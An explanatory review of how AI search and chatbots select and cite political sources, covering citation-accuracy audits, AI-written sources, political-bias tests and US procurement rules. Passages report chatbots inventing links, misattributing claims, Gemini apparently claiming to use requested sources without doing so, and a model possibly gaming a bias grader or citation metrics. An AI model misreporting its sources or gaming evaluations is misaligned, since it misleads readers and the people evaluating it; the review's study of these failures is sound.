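Pinto and colleagues' findings concern ratings, not citations. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) similarly asked nine models to rate the credibility of news outlets. They point out that AI systems that answer from the web have to judge their sources somehow.

Ratings probably affect citations somewhat, since outlets' names modestly affected which articles models cited from fixed source pools. But a high rating can't help a think tank whose reports never appear in the search results.

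A researcher could test whether a model's ratings of the 26 think tanks are linked to its citations by asking it for the ratings and then giving it pairs of the think tanks' reports to cite from, with the names swapped half of the time. With only 26 think tanks, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.53, and would probably not detect a much weaker one.

### Better research or a different selection

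The best evidence of a real difference in research comes from Furnas, LaPira and Wang, in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, published in 2025. They examined 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideology. Documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite scientific papers as those from right-leaning ones. (The figure comes from a logistic regression, so it may refer to odds, in which case the ratio of probabilities is smaller.)

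The papers themselves differed less. Of those that only the left cited, 44% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 38% of those that only the right cited. Preprints, which haven't passed peer review, made up 1.7% on the left and 3.4% on the right.

A model that had learned of this difference might reasonably rate left-leaning think tanks higher on research quality. It's harder to see why it should also rate them higher on moral integrity, and the gap on objectivity was even larger than the gap on research quality.

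A think tank can also cite a lot of science without doing good research. Furnas and colleagues note that scientists are mostly Democrats and may study questions that interest the left, which would give left-leaning think tanks more to cite. Furnas and colleagues' own funders include two progressive organizations, Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, as well as the Alfred P. Sloan and Peter G. Peterson foundations. A reader who discounts AEI's study because of who produced it should at least notice who funded this one.

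One comparison looked at two think tank reports on the minimum wage, one by the Urban Institute, which is left of centre, and one by the Employment Policies Institute. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how a higher minimum wage affects different groups. The Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs and labor supply. Together, the reports cited 62 papers, and just one appeared in both.

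These reports closely resemble invented answers A and B. An AI system that cites one also passes on that report's selection of research, but the reader sees only a single link. Clicking on it may not help, since the report's own references mostly lead to one part of the evidence.

Think tanks are not much more balanced when they cite other think tanks. Kim and colleagues found that left-leaning think tanks cite one another about ten times as often as they cite right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cite one another a little over twice as often as they cite left-leaning ones. Their study shares two authors and a database with the earlier one.

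Kim and colleagues conclude that the left is more insular, and they find that its insularity has grown. But the difference in these ratios could partly come from supply. Suppose that the left publishes *k* times as much citable material as the right, and that both sides prefer their own work by the same factor *h*. Taking the ratios as 10 and 2,

*h* × *k* = 10 and *h* / *k* = 2,

which gives *h* ≈ 4.5 and *k* ≈ 2.2. If the left published a little over twice as much, the two sides could be equally insular and still produce these ratios.

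Both sides cite non-ideological bodies such as RAND more often when their documents draw on science. A report with many scientific references may therefore be a better way to find other views, although Kim and colleagues can't tell whether science reduces the division or is cited more on topics that are already less divided.

### What AI answers cite and disclose

No published audit appears to count citations of think tanks separately, so it isn't known how often AI answers cite them or which side the cited ones favor. Yang's audit had no category for think tanks and left 60.1% of citations unclassified. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* groups think tanks with international organizations in a "research" category.

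*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search, suggests that AI answers could cite think tanks often on some subjects. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, received 212 of about 32,700 citations, almost as many as The Guardian (218). The audit classifies the institute as an international organization, like the United Nations. Climate agencies also rank high on the audit's list of most-cited websites, so many of the questions were probably about the environment, and other think tanks may receive far fewer citations on other subjects.

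A test involving partisan news sites, rather than think tanks, suggests that chatbots may not volunteer a source's politics. The rating company NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on American elections in 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one website that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political network. Only one of those 81 answers identified a cited site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it benefits from such findings. Chatbots might also disclose the politics of famous think tanks more often, because those politics are well known.

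Journalists rarely labeled the politics of the think tanks they cited. Groseclose and Milyo excluded citations with a political label, such as "the conservative Heritage Foundation", because they wanted cases where the writer treated the group as a disinterested expert. This removed only about 5% of news citations.

Labels describing a think tank's politics or funders could make readers more cautious. Warnings that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party made it less persuasive, but those warnings were about a whole system, and a short label on one institute might have less effect. An experiment could show readers the same paragraph about the minimum wage, credited to the Employment Policies Institute by name alone, with its political leaning, or with its main funders, and ask how neutral the paragraph seems.

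Labels can be one-sided too. The New York Times and *CBS Evening News* labeled conservative think tanks more often than liberal ones, while *Special Report* on Fox News did the opposite. A chatbot that learned either pattern would warn readers mainly about one side's experts.

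## How often citations in AI answers are wrong or invented

Labeling a think tank's politics helps little if the cited report doesn't exist or doesn't contain the claim attributed to it. Every citation in the two hypothetical minimum-wage answers was accurate, but real AI systems make many citation errors, which researchers have been counting since 2023.

### Citation recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of citation support. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer with one perfect citation and nine uncited statements has high precision and low recall.

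Suppose an AI system answers a question about a state's minimum wage in four sentences with five citations, all invented for this example.

| Sentence | What the cited pages say | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state raised its minimum wage to $15 in 2024. | Source 1 gives the year and the amount. Source 2 gives only the year. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Restaurants then cut jobs and raised prices. | Source 3 reports the job cuts. Source 4 reports the price rises. | Yes | 2 of 2 |
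| Most small businesses opposed the rise. | Source 5 is a poll of restaurant owners in one city. | No | 0 of 1 |
| About 200,000 workers got a raise. | No citation | No | – |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Sources 3 and 4 count because together they support the whole sentence. Source 2 doesn't count because partial support counts only when no single source supports the whole sentence.

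Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. The last sentence lowers recall even if its number is right, and the first would count as supported even if source 1 were wrong.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Three of the table's examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters.

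| Failure | Example | What a reader who clicks will find |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Three chatbots gave Norway's broadcaster NRK plausible addresses for pages that didn't exist | An error page |
| Dead link | A newspaper has deleted the cited story | An error page |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Perplexity said that a German news program describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the cited page doesn't | A page without the claim |
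| Real source, missing qualification | Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006 | A page that matches the claim but is almost 20 years old |

Readers can't tell the first two failures apart, which matters on political subjects. NRK pointed out that if an answer on a polarizing topic includes an invented link to its site, people could think NRK had removed a story without explanation.

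The last failure is the hardest to measure because the words in the answer may match the source. In another case, Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, but the cited page was an interview in which the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra gave this as his opinion.

### The first large audits

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues sent 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human judges found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences in the answers, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The share of citations that supported their sentence ranged from 63.6% for YouChat to 89.5% for Bing Chat. Only 11.1% of YouChat's sentences were fully supported by citations.

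Citations were somewhat less reliable on debatable subjects. Precision was 70.3% for debate topics and 67.8% for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, compared with 81.5% for the easiest group of Google queries, which had a short answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. A language model wrote the debate topics, so they may not resemble what people ask.

Liu and colleagues also report that systems with less precise citations seemed more useful to the judges, with a correlation of −0.96. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the correlation is based on the averages of just four systems. Their explanation is still plausible. Bing Chat often copied sentences from the pages it cited, which kept its citations accurate even when the sentences didn't answer the question.

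Most of the products were different by February 2025, when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes the test. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of these excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

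The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Grok 3's answers to 200 queries included 154 citations that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers.

The 60% figure doesn't measure how often citations in ordinary AI answers are wrong, because few people paste in a paragraph and ask where it came from. Some of the publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, so the best available response was often to say that the source couldn't be found. The researchers ran each query once, and they warn that a second run would probably give different answers. But the task resembles adding sources to a finished answer, since in both cases the system has to find a document that matches an existing text.

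### News answers in 18 countries

In a study by the EBU and BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025, then rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common.

| Chatbot | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
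|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| Copilot | 15% |
| Perplexity | 15% |
| All four | 31% |

Gemini accounts for more than half of the sourcing problems. Without it, the average share of answers with such problems would be 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of links that didn't include CBC.

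The instructions may have caused some of this, since each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini only claimed to do so. Ordinary users rarely make such a request. The broadcasters also have an interest in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work, but they published many of the answers they criticize.

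Several of the questions were political. Journalists found significant problems, not counting sourcing, in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The figure was only 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but it was 47% for the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, a factual question whose answer had kept changing. So political disagreement is only one of the things that make a question hard.

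Some errors made a source appear to take a side. A Georgian broadcaster had not covered whether Elon Musk gave a Nazi salute, but Perplexity concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he didn't. In an answer about Orbán, Gemini put the phrase "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" in quotation marks and cited a page that doesn't contain it.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among answers to its own questions, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The rounds covered 362 and 237 answers respectively, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The first round had also used paid versions of three of the chatbots, which makes the improvement more impressive if paid versions are better. The share of answers with significant sourcing problems fell to between 10% and 15% for every chatbot except Gemini, where it stayed at about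 47%.

### Checking political claims

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* mainly tests whether models can judge political claims. The researchers gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that it lacked information.

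The main score is macro F1. For each of the six verdicts, it combines how often the model was right when it chose that verdict with the share it found of all claims that deserved that verdict. The researchers average the results, and a perfect score is 1.

Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models that reason before answering didn't consistently do better. Those that improved gained 0.06 on average, and one of Google's scored slightly lower. Web search raised the score by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but Google's models did worse with search.

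The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, chosen automatically for their similarity to the claim. With these summaries, GPT-4o scored 0.90 without web search. Adding the summaries to web search raised the score by a further 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for GPT-4o mini.

These gains are not very surprising, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The six summaries supplied included the one for the exact claim 98% of the time, so a model mostly had to recognize it and copy the verdict. The gains show that models can use a good source when they have one, but we can infer little from them about how models would weigh evidence on a question that no fact-checker has settled.

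GPT-4o with search included a link in 64% of its fact-checks and linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim being checked in 46%. Other frequent sources included FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN and the websites of the US Senate and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One of Google's two search models gave a link in 14 of its roughly 6,100 fact-checks, and the other gave none.

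PolitiFact was therefore both the most-cited source and the answer key. A model would have lost marks for relying on another fact-checker that disagreed with PolitiFact about a claim.

### Citations on debate questions

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured separately how one-sided AI answers were and how well they were cited. In August 2025, they put 303 questions to nine AI systems, including some "deep research" modes, which search repeatedly and write a long report. Of the 303 questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies.

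The researchers call an answer one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against. Their "citation accuracy" is the same idea as citation precision, and it covers all the questions, not only the debates.

| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 79.1% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 58.0% |
| YouChat, deep research | 63.1% | 72.3% |
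| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 31.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 50.3% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 62.1% |

(The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%.)

The questions probably made the answers more one-sided. The paper's example, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", asks for the arguments on one side. A person answering it in an exam would mostly list reasons why it can't. The definition of one-sidedness is lenient, though, because an answer with nine statements for and one against doesn't count as one-sided.

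The citation figures are also uncertain, because a language model checked whether each source supported each statement, and its results had a correlation of only 0.62 with human judgments.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, and 58% of the citations were accurate. Yet the researchers also report that the sources supported only 2.5% of the relevant statements, or about one statement in every six reports. Both figures can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the researchers' system considered irrelevant to the question.

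### What has improved

The clearest progress is on dead links. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested every link the systems cited and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They called a dead link stale if the archive had a copy and invented if it didn't.

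Across ten systems from 2025, between 3% and 13% of the cited web addresses appeared to be invented, and 5% to 18% didn't work, whatever the reason. Rao and colleagues treat their figures for invented addresses as a lower bound, but their method would count a real page as invented if the archive had never saved it.

Longer lists of sources weren't more reliable. In a separate test on questions from 32 academic and professional fields, GPT-5.1 cited 46 web addresses per question, and 8.5% of them failed, or about four dead links per answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 11, and 4.2% failed. Google's deep research mode was the worst of the ten earlier systems, with about 15 invented addresses among the 113 in a typical report.

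Rao and colleagues then let three models check their own links with a small program and replace the bad ones. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another count in the same paper gives a figure of 1.8% for GPT-5.1's invented links alone, and the program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses. Even so, an AI company could remove most dead links with little effort.

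A link can work without supporting the answer. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, examined conversations donated by 613 users and tested four newer models on 1,000 of the users' prompts. The answers were largely based on the search results, though some claims came from results the model had read but not cited. Claims with no basis in the search results, which probably came from the model's memory, were often inaccurate.

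Searching didn't always make answers more accurate. When Amani and colleagues turned search off for the prompts where each model had chosen to use it, the average accuracy rating fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5 for GPT-5.3 but rose slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 3.29 to 3.41. A language model gave these ratings, and most of the prompts presumably weren't political.

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard gave six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots mostly corrected the false stories and did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

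In the other test, reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the sensitive questions. Most of the remaining faults were subtler. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and they credited sources inconsistently.

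AI answers to political questions therefore seem to contain fewer outright falsehoods than they used to, but they still omit qualifications and attribute claims inconsistently. It's harder to tell how much citation support has improved, because none of these studies repeats an earlier one with newer models. Rao and Amani also tested older Claude and GPT models than the ones Hagar used to study source selection.

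### Sources that AI wrote

A citation can pass all the tests described so far and still lead to a page that another AI system wrote. *Synthetic Sources?* describes an audit in which researchers typed 712 questions on politics, health and the environment into the ordinary web pages of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 26,266 different sources, could read the text of 19,154, and ran those through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing.

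Pangram classified about 16% of the readable sources as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Among the websites with the most such pages was factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool and says that it isn't perfect.

The audit's figure for politics, 11.1%, may not be comparable with its higher overall figure, because the researchers appear to have divided by all the political sources, including those they couldn't read. If they could read political pages as often as other pages, the share among readable political pages could be as high as 15%. The paper also gives two different numbers of political questions, 257 and 175.

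The true shares may be higher, because the detector misses some AI writing. It made no mistakes on 200 texts by humans, but it failed to flag 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of the cited pages, the overall share would be about

16% / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 23%.

AI-generated pages can be accurate, and the researchers didn't check whether these were. They found some on official websites, where a person may have used AI to tidy up the language. On contested questions, such a page might repeat a claim from other AI answers, and a reader who followed the link would then think an independent source had confirmed it.

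### Do the mistakes favor one side?

Citation errors could affect both sides of a question equally, or they could make the support for each side look more balanced than it is. Suppose an AI system's answers about the minimum wage contain 50 citations for the claim that it causes job losses and 50 against. If 20% of the citations on each side don't support their claims, 40 good ones remain on each side. If 10% of those for and 30% of those against fail, 45 and 35 remain. A reader who doesn't check the citations sees 50 on each side in both cases.

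Citation errors can also favor one side. Unlike getting a study's date wrong, citing a study with an uncertain result as proof of job losses makes one side look stronger. In the medical literature that Greenberg studied, authors repeatedly cited papers as support for a belief when the papers didn't support it, so their errors weren't just random.

The audits described here don't settle whether AI systems' errors favor one side. The EBU and BBC counted problems without sorting them by political side. The main results of the political fact-checking study don't show whether models were harsher on claims by Democrats or by Republicans. NPR and NewsGuard used false stories from China, Iran and Russia, so their test can't show how chatbots treat false stories that favor those countries' opponents.

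Narayanan Venkit and colleagues come closest. They show that GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to two opposite versions of the same debate question, agreeing with the premise both times. This suggests that the slant came from the question rather than a fixed political preference, but it is an example, not a systematic comparison.

Citation errors may follow a political pattern. If unsupported claims come from a model's memory, they may share any lean in its training text. If a system can't access one side's newspapers, it may have to support that side's arguments with pages that only mention them in passing.

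A direct test would be fairly easy. Researchers could take answers to debate questions, have people label each cited claim as favoring one side, the other or neither, and then check the citations without knowing the labels. They would need about 290 citations on each side to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 20% from one of 30%, and more in practice, since citations in the same answer tend to share faults. They should also ask each question in both directions, to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the system.

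### Why accurate citations can still be skewed

Recall and precision don't measure whether an answer favors one side in selecting its evidence. Each of the two invented minimum-wage answers opens with an uncited remark that economists disagree, followed by three accurately cited claims. Both therefore score 100% on precision and 75% on recall, and a good citation for the opening remark would raise recall to 100%. Their readers would still come away with opposite impressions of the evidence on jobs.

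In the DeepTRACE audit, Copilot's citations were about twice as accurate as those of GPT-5 with web search, but its answers to debate questions were more often one-sided.

In the Icelandic study *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, answers from the first run leaned furthest right on questions that required reasoning about policy. Checking every link in those answers for accuracy wouldn't have revealed the lean.

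Fixing broken links might not change how much people trust an answer, since in Li and Aral's experiment one bad link made no detectable difference to trust. But it would help researchers, because an audit that scores citations by website will count an invented address on a newspaper's site as a citation of that newspaper unless someone checks that the page exists.

Pressure for accurate citations could make selection worse. The most useful sentence in an answer about the minimum wage might be that most good studies find small effects on employment. Three links to individual studies can't support that sentence, because they don't show what the other studies found. Training a system to maximize citation recall and precision would reward it for dropping the sentence and reporting the three studies one by one, unless it could find a review that made the same point.

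## Whether tests of political neutrality examine sources, and what could correct a skew

AI companies test their models for political bias as well as for accuracy, and the US government now requires political neutrality in the AI it buys. Most published tests evaluate the text of an answer but barely examine its sources.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing to answer without good reason. GPT-4o scored 0.107, o3 scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models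 scored about 30% lower.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most questions people ask it aren't political. If one response in 200 dealt with a contested question, that estimate would allow bias in up to 2% of those responses.

The test leaves out web search, which OpenAI says involves "separate systems for retrieval and source selection", so it can't detect a skew in the search results or in the model's choice among them. OpenAI does count "selective evidence" as a form of bias, even when every fact is correct, so the grader might mark down invented answer A for covering job losses so briefly. But the grader would judge the text without information about which documents the model could have cited.

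One part of the test could reward misleading references. A model loses points for presenting a political opinion as its own, so it could improve its score by attributing the same opinion to a think tank. The reporters Tuchman studied used quotations in much the same way. The answer could still lose points for one-sided coverage, though.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a policy and one for an essay attacking it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks whether the two responses are similarly detailed and helpful.

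| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs and agreed with Claude 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. This shows that the AI graders are consistent, but they could all be missing the same problem.

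Anthropic's test comes closer to examining sources than OpenAI's. Its grader compares the strength of the evidence on each side, and some requests are for research that supports a position. But Anthropic doesn't mention web search or any check of references, and a grader that sees only the text could easily mistake a fabricated study for a strong one.

A model that gave answer A to someone who wanted the case for a higher minimum wage, and answer B to someone who wanted the case against, would deserve a high score. But someone who asks a neutral question gets only one answer, and the pairs also don't show which side its sources would favor. On a separate measure, Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The grader looks partly for words like "however", so A and B might count as acknowledging opposing views just because they open by saying that economists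 disagree.

Anthropic has published its requests and grading instructions, so other researchers could run the test with web search on, save the search results, and compare the sources a model cites for each side. They would also need to add neutral questions.

### What the US government asks for

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only AI models that follow two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply them. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing policy.

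The first principle, truth-seeking, requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to indicate uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

Under the memo, agencies must ask sellers for basic documents, such as a summary of the model and its rules of use, and for a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of bias tests and for features that make a model cite its sources. The memo treats citations as a way to see where an answer came from, but includes no test of how the model selects them. A system that produced answer A could meet all of these requests. Hickok (2026) also criticizes the memo for letting sellers evaluate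 their own models. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has proposed contract terms that cover sources in more detail. Under a March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, any system that searches for documents would have had to provide direct links to the material it used, along with relevant excerpts. Agencies could then have easily checked whether the cited sources supported an answer. But the requirement didn't cover documents that a system found but didn't use, which an agency would need to see to judge how the system selected its sources.

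In June, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments on a revised draft. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the draft would forbid contractors to intentionally embed partisan judgments through "RAG references", among other methods. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and the model writes from them. The rule would presumably apply to a contractor who let a system search only one side's websites. It would probably not apply to an unintended skew, such as one caused by search rankings, blocked crawlers or a preference the model learned in training.

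The government could also run its own bias tests on a contractor's system. It would have to reveal the tests only if it used the results against the contractor, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the tests covered sources. EPIC, a privacy organization, objects that the draft doesn't define ideological neutrality and so gives officials a lot of discretion. Most contractors use or adapt another company's model, and CGP (2026), a contractors' association, says they generally can't guarantee its neutrality.

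### Neutrality as equal approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the neutral answer as the one with the highest approval among those that readers on both sides of an issue approve of equally.

To find it, they first discard any answer that another one beats, meaning that the other has higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other side. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two sides' approval scores, the neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap,

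|*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

The researchers chose 20 American policy issues that depend largely on values, including abortion, gun control and a $15 minimum wage. For each issue they took ten questions, nearly all adapted from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favor of a policy to strongly against it. Five models answered every question in their usual way. For each question, GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced response. The balanced response gave each side one short paragraph of equal length and ended by describing the trade-offs. In total, there were 1,600 responses.

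Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one response on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1. It assigns participants to a side by their position on each issue, so a Republican who opposes the death penalty counts as liberal on that issue.

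| Response | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

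Liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's default responses almost equally, but both approved of the balanced format more. Grok's approval was also close to equal only on average, since its responses pleased liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others. The balanced format was the most neutral of the eight, by the researchers' definition, on 12 of the 20 issues.

On average, each side's approval of the balanced response was only 0.06 lower than its approval of an argument for its own position. The drop was much larger on a few issues, reaching 26% among opponents of legal abortion. Every balanced response contained both sides, so Stray and colleagues think these people objected to seeing the other side at all.

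Fairness ratings are more relevant to perceived neutrality. Readers found an argument for their own side about as fair as a balanced response. Agreement that the response was fair was at most 2% lower for the balanced one.

The experiment doesn't show how references affect any of this. The models' instructions asked for about 150 words and didn't ask for sources, and the paper doesn't mention web search. Some responses may have named a study or a statistic anyway. Participants complained about missing evidence or citations in 10% to 12% of the responses they strongly disliked, depending on the type, and about unreliable or biased sources in only 1% or 2%.

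### Why both sides might approve of a misleading answer

If the balanced format did include references, a test based on equal approval could reward the wrong ones. In the earlier example of twenty minimum-wage studies, eight of the ten strong studies found job losses, but including the weak studies made the total ten on each side. Suppose one answer cites three studies from each side, and another explains that most of the strong studies found losses. The first answer could get more equal approval, even though the second describes the evidence more accurately.

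| Answer | Supporters of a higher minimum | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three studies from each side | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Most strong studies found losses | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

Neither answer does better than the other with both sides, so both are on the frontier, and the first ranks higher because its gap is smaller. If the weak studies deserve little weight, the first answer misleads both supporters and opponents about jobs. Yet neither group has an obvious reason to complain, because each sees three respectable studies that agree with it.

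Stray and colleagues accept that approval isn't the same as truth, but they expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side and to weak arguments for their own. They present this as a hypothesis for future research. The hypothesis is plausible for familiar arguments about abortion or gun rights, which committed people know well, but less so for sources. Readers would have to know about studies that the answer doesn't mention, and few even open the links they are given.

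Researchers could test the hypothesis by having participants rate an answer, read a summary of the evidence that experts from both sides had agreed on, and rate the answer again. If approval fell among participants on both sides, the first ratings had depended on their not knowing that evidence.

### Labels and two-sided sourcing

The easiest correction is to tell the model to be neutral. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues in which a small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral, and more users trusted them. This may not work for sources, since a similar instruction backfired in Dai and colleagues' experiment with older models.

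Another option is to name a source's affiliation, for example by writing "the Employment Policies Institute, a right-leaning think tank". The fact-checking experiments with colored badges showed that readers can use this kind of information. But labels could also make readers dismiss good research, since DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings weakened arguments that most economists accept.

Someone must also choose the label, and raters disagree even about well-known think tanks such as AEI. Stating who funds an institute is less open to dispute than calling it right-leaning. Neither kind of label would help with answers A and B, which cite universities, a government report and newspapers. Labels also do nothing about sources that an answer leaves out.

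A system could instead cite the best source for each side. The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people should hear opposing views in their most persuasive form, and Stray and colleagues built their balanced responses in a similar way, by having GPT-5.4 write each side's case separately and then combine the two. A system with web search could look for each side's strongest document before writing. Stray and colleagues' results suggest that both sides would accept this format, but they tested arguments rather than references. It's also unclear who should choose the best sources. For the minimum wage, one option is to ask economists on each side of the debate which study they would most want readers to see.

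Another option is to balance the pool of sources before the model chooses from it. For example, the system could search once for evidence of job losses and once for evidence against them, then pass on equal numbers of results. Experiments with balanced pools suggest that this would remove much, but not all, of the lean in cited outlets. The text could still be slanted, as it was in Lai and colleagues' tests with one article from each side and one from the centre.

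### The false-balance objection

Balancing sources can make a settled question look open. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model would seem more neutral "at the cost of honesty" if it gave equal weight to false or fringe claims, such as denial of climate change or of the effectiveness of vaccines. If one side rejects the scientific consensus more often, an honest model will appear to favor the other side.

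A balanced source pool could easily cause this problem. Suppose a search finds eight documents that report no job losses and two that report some, and the system keeps two of each. The reader loses nothing if the six discarded documents were copies of a single news agency story, but misses most of the evidence if they were careful, independent studies.

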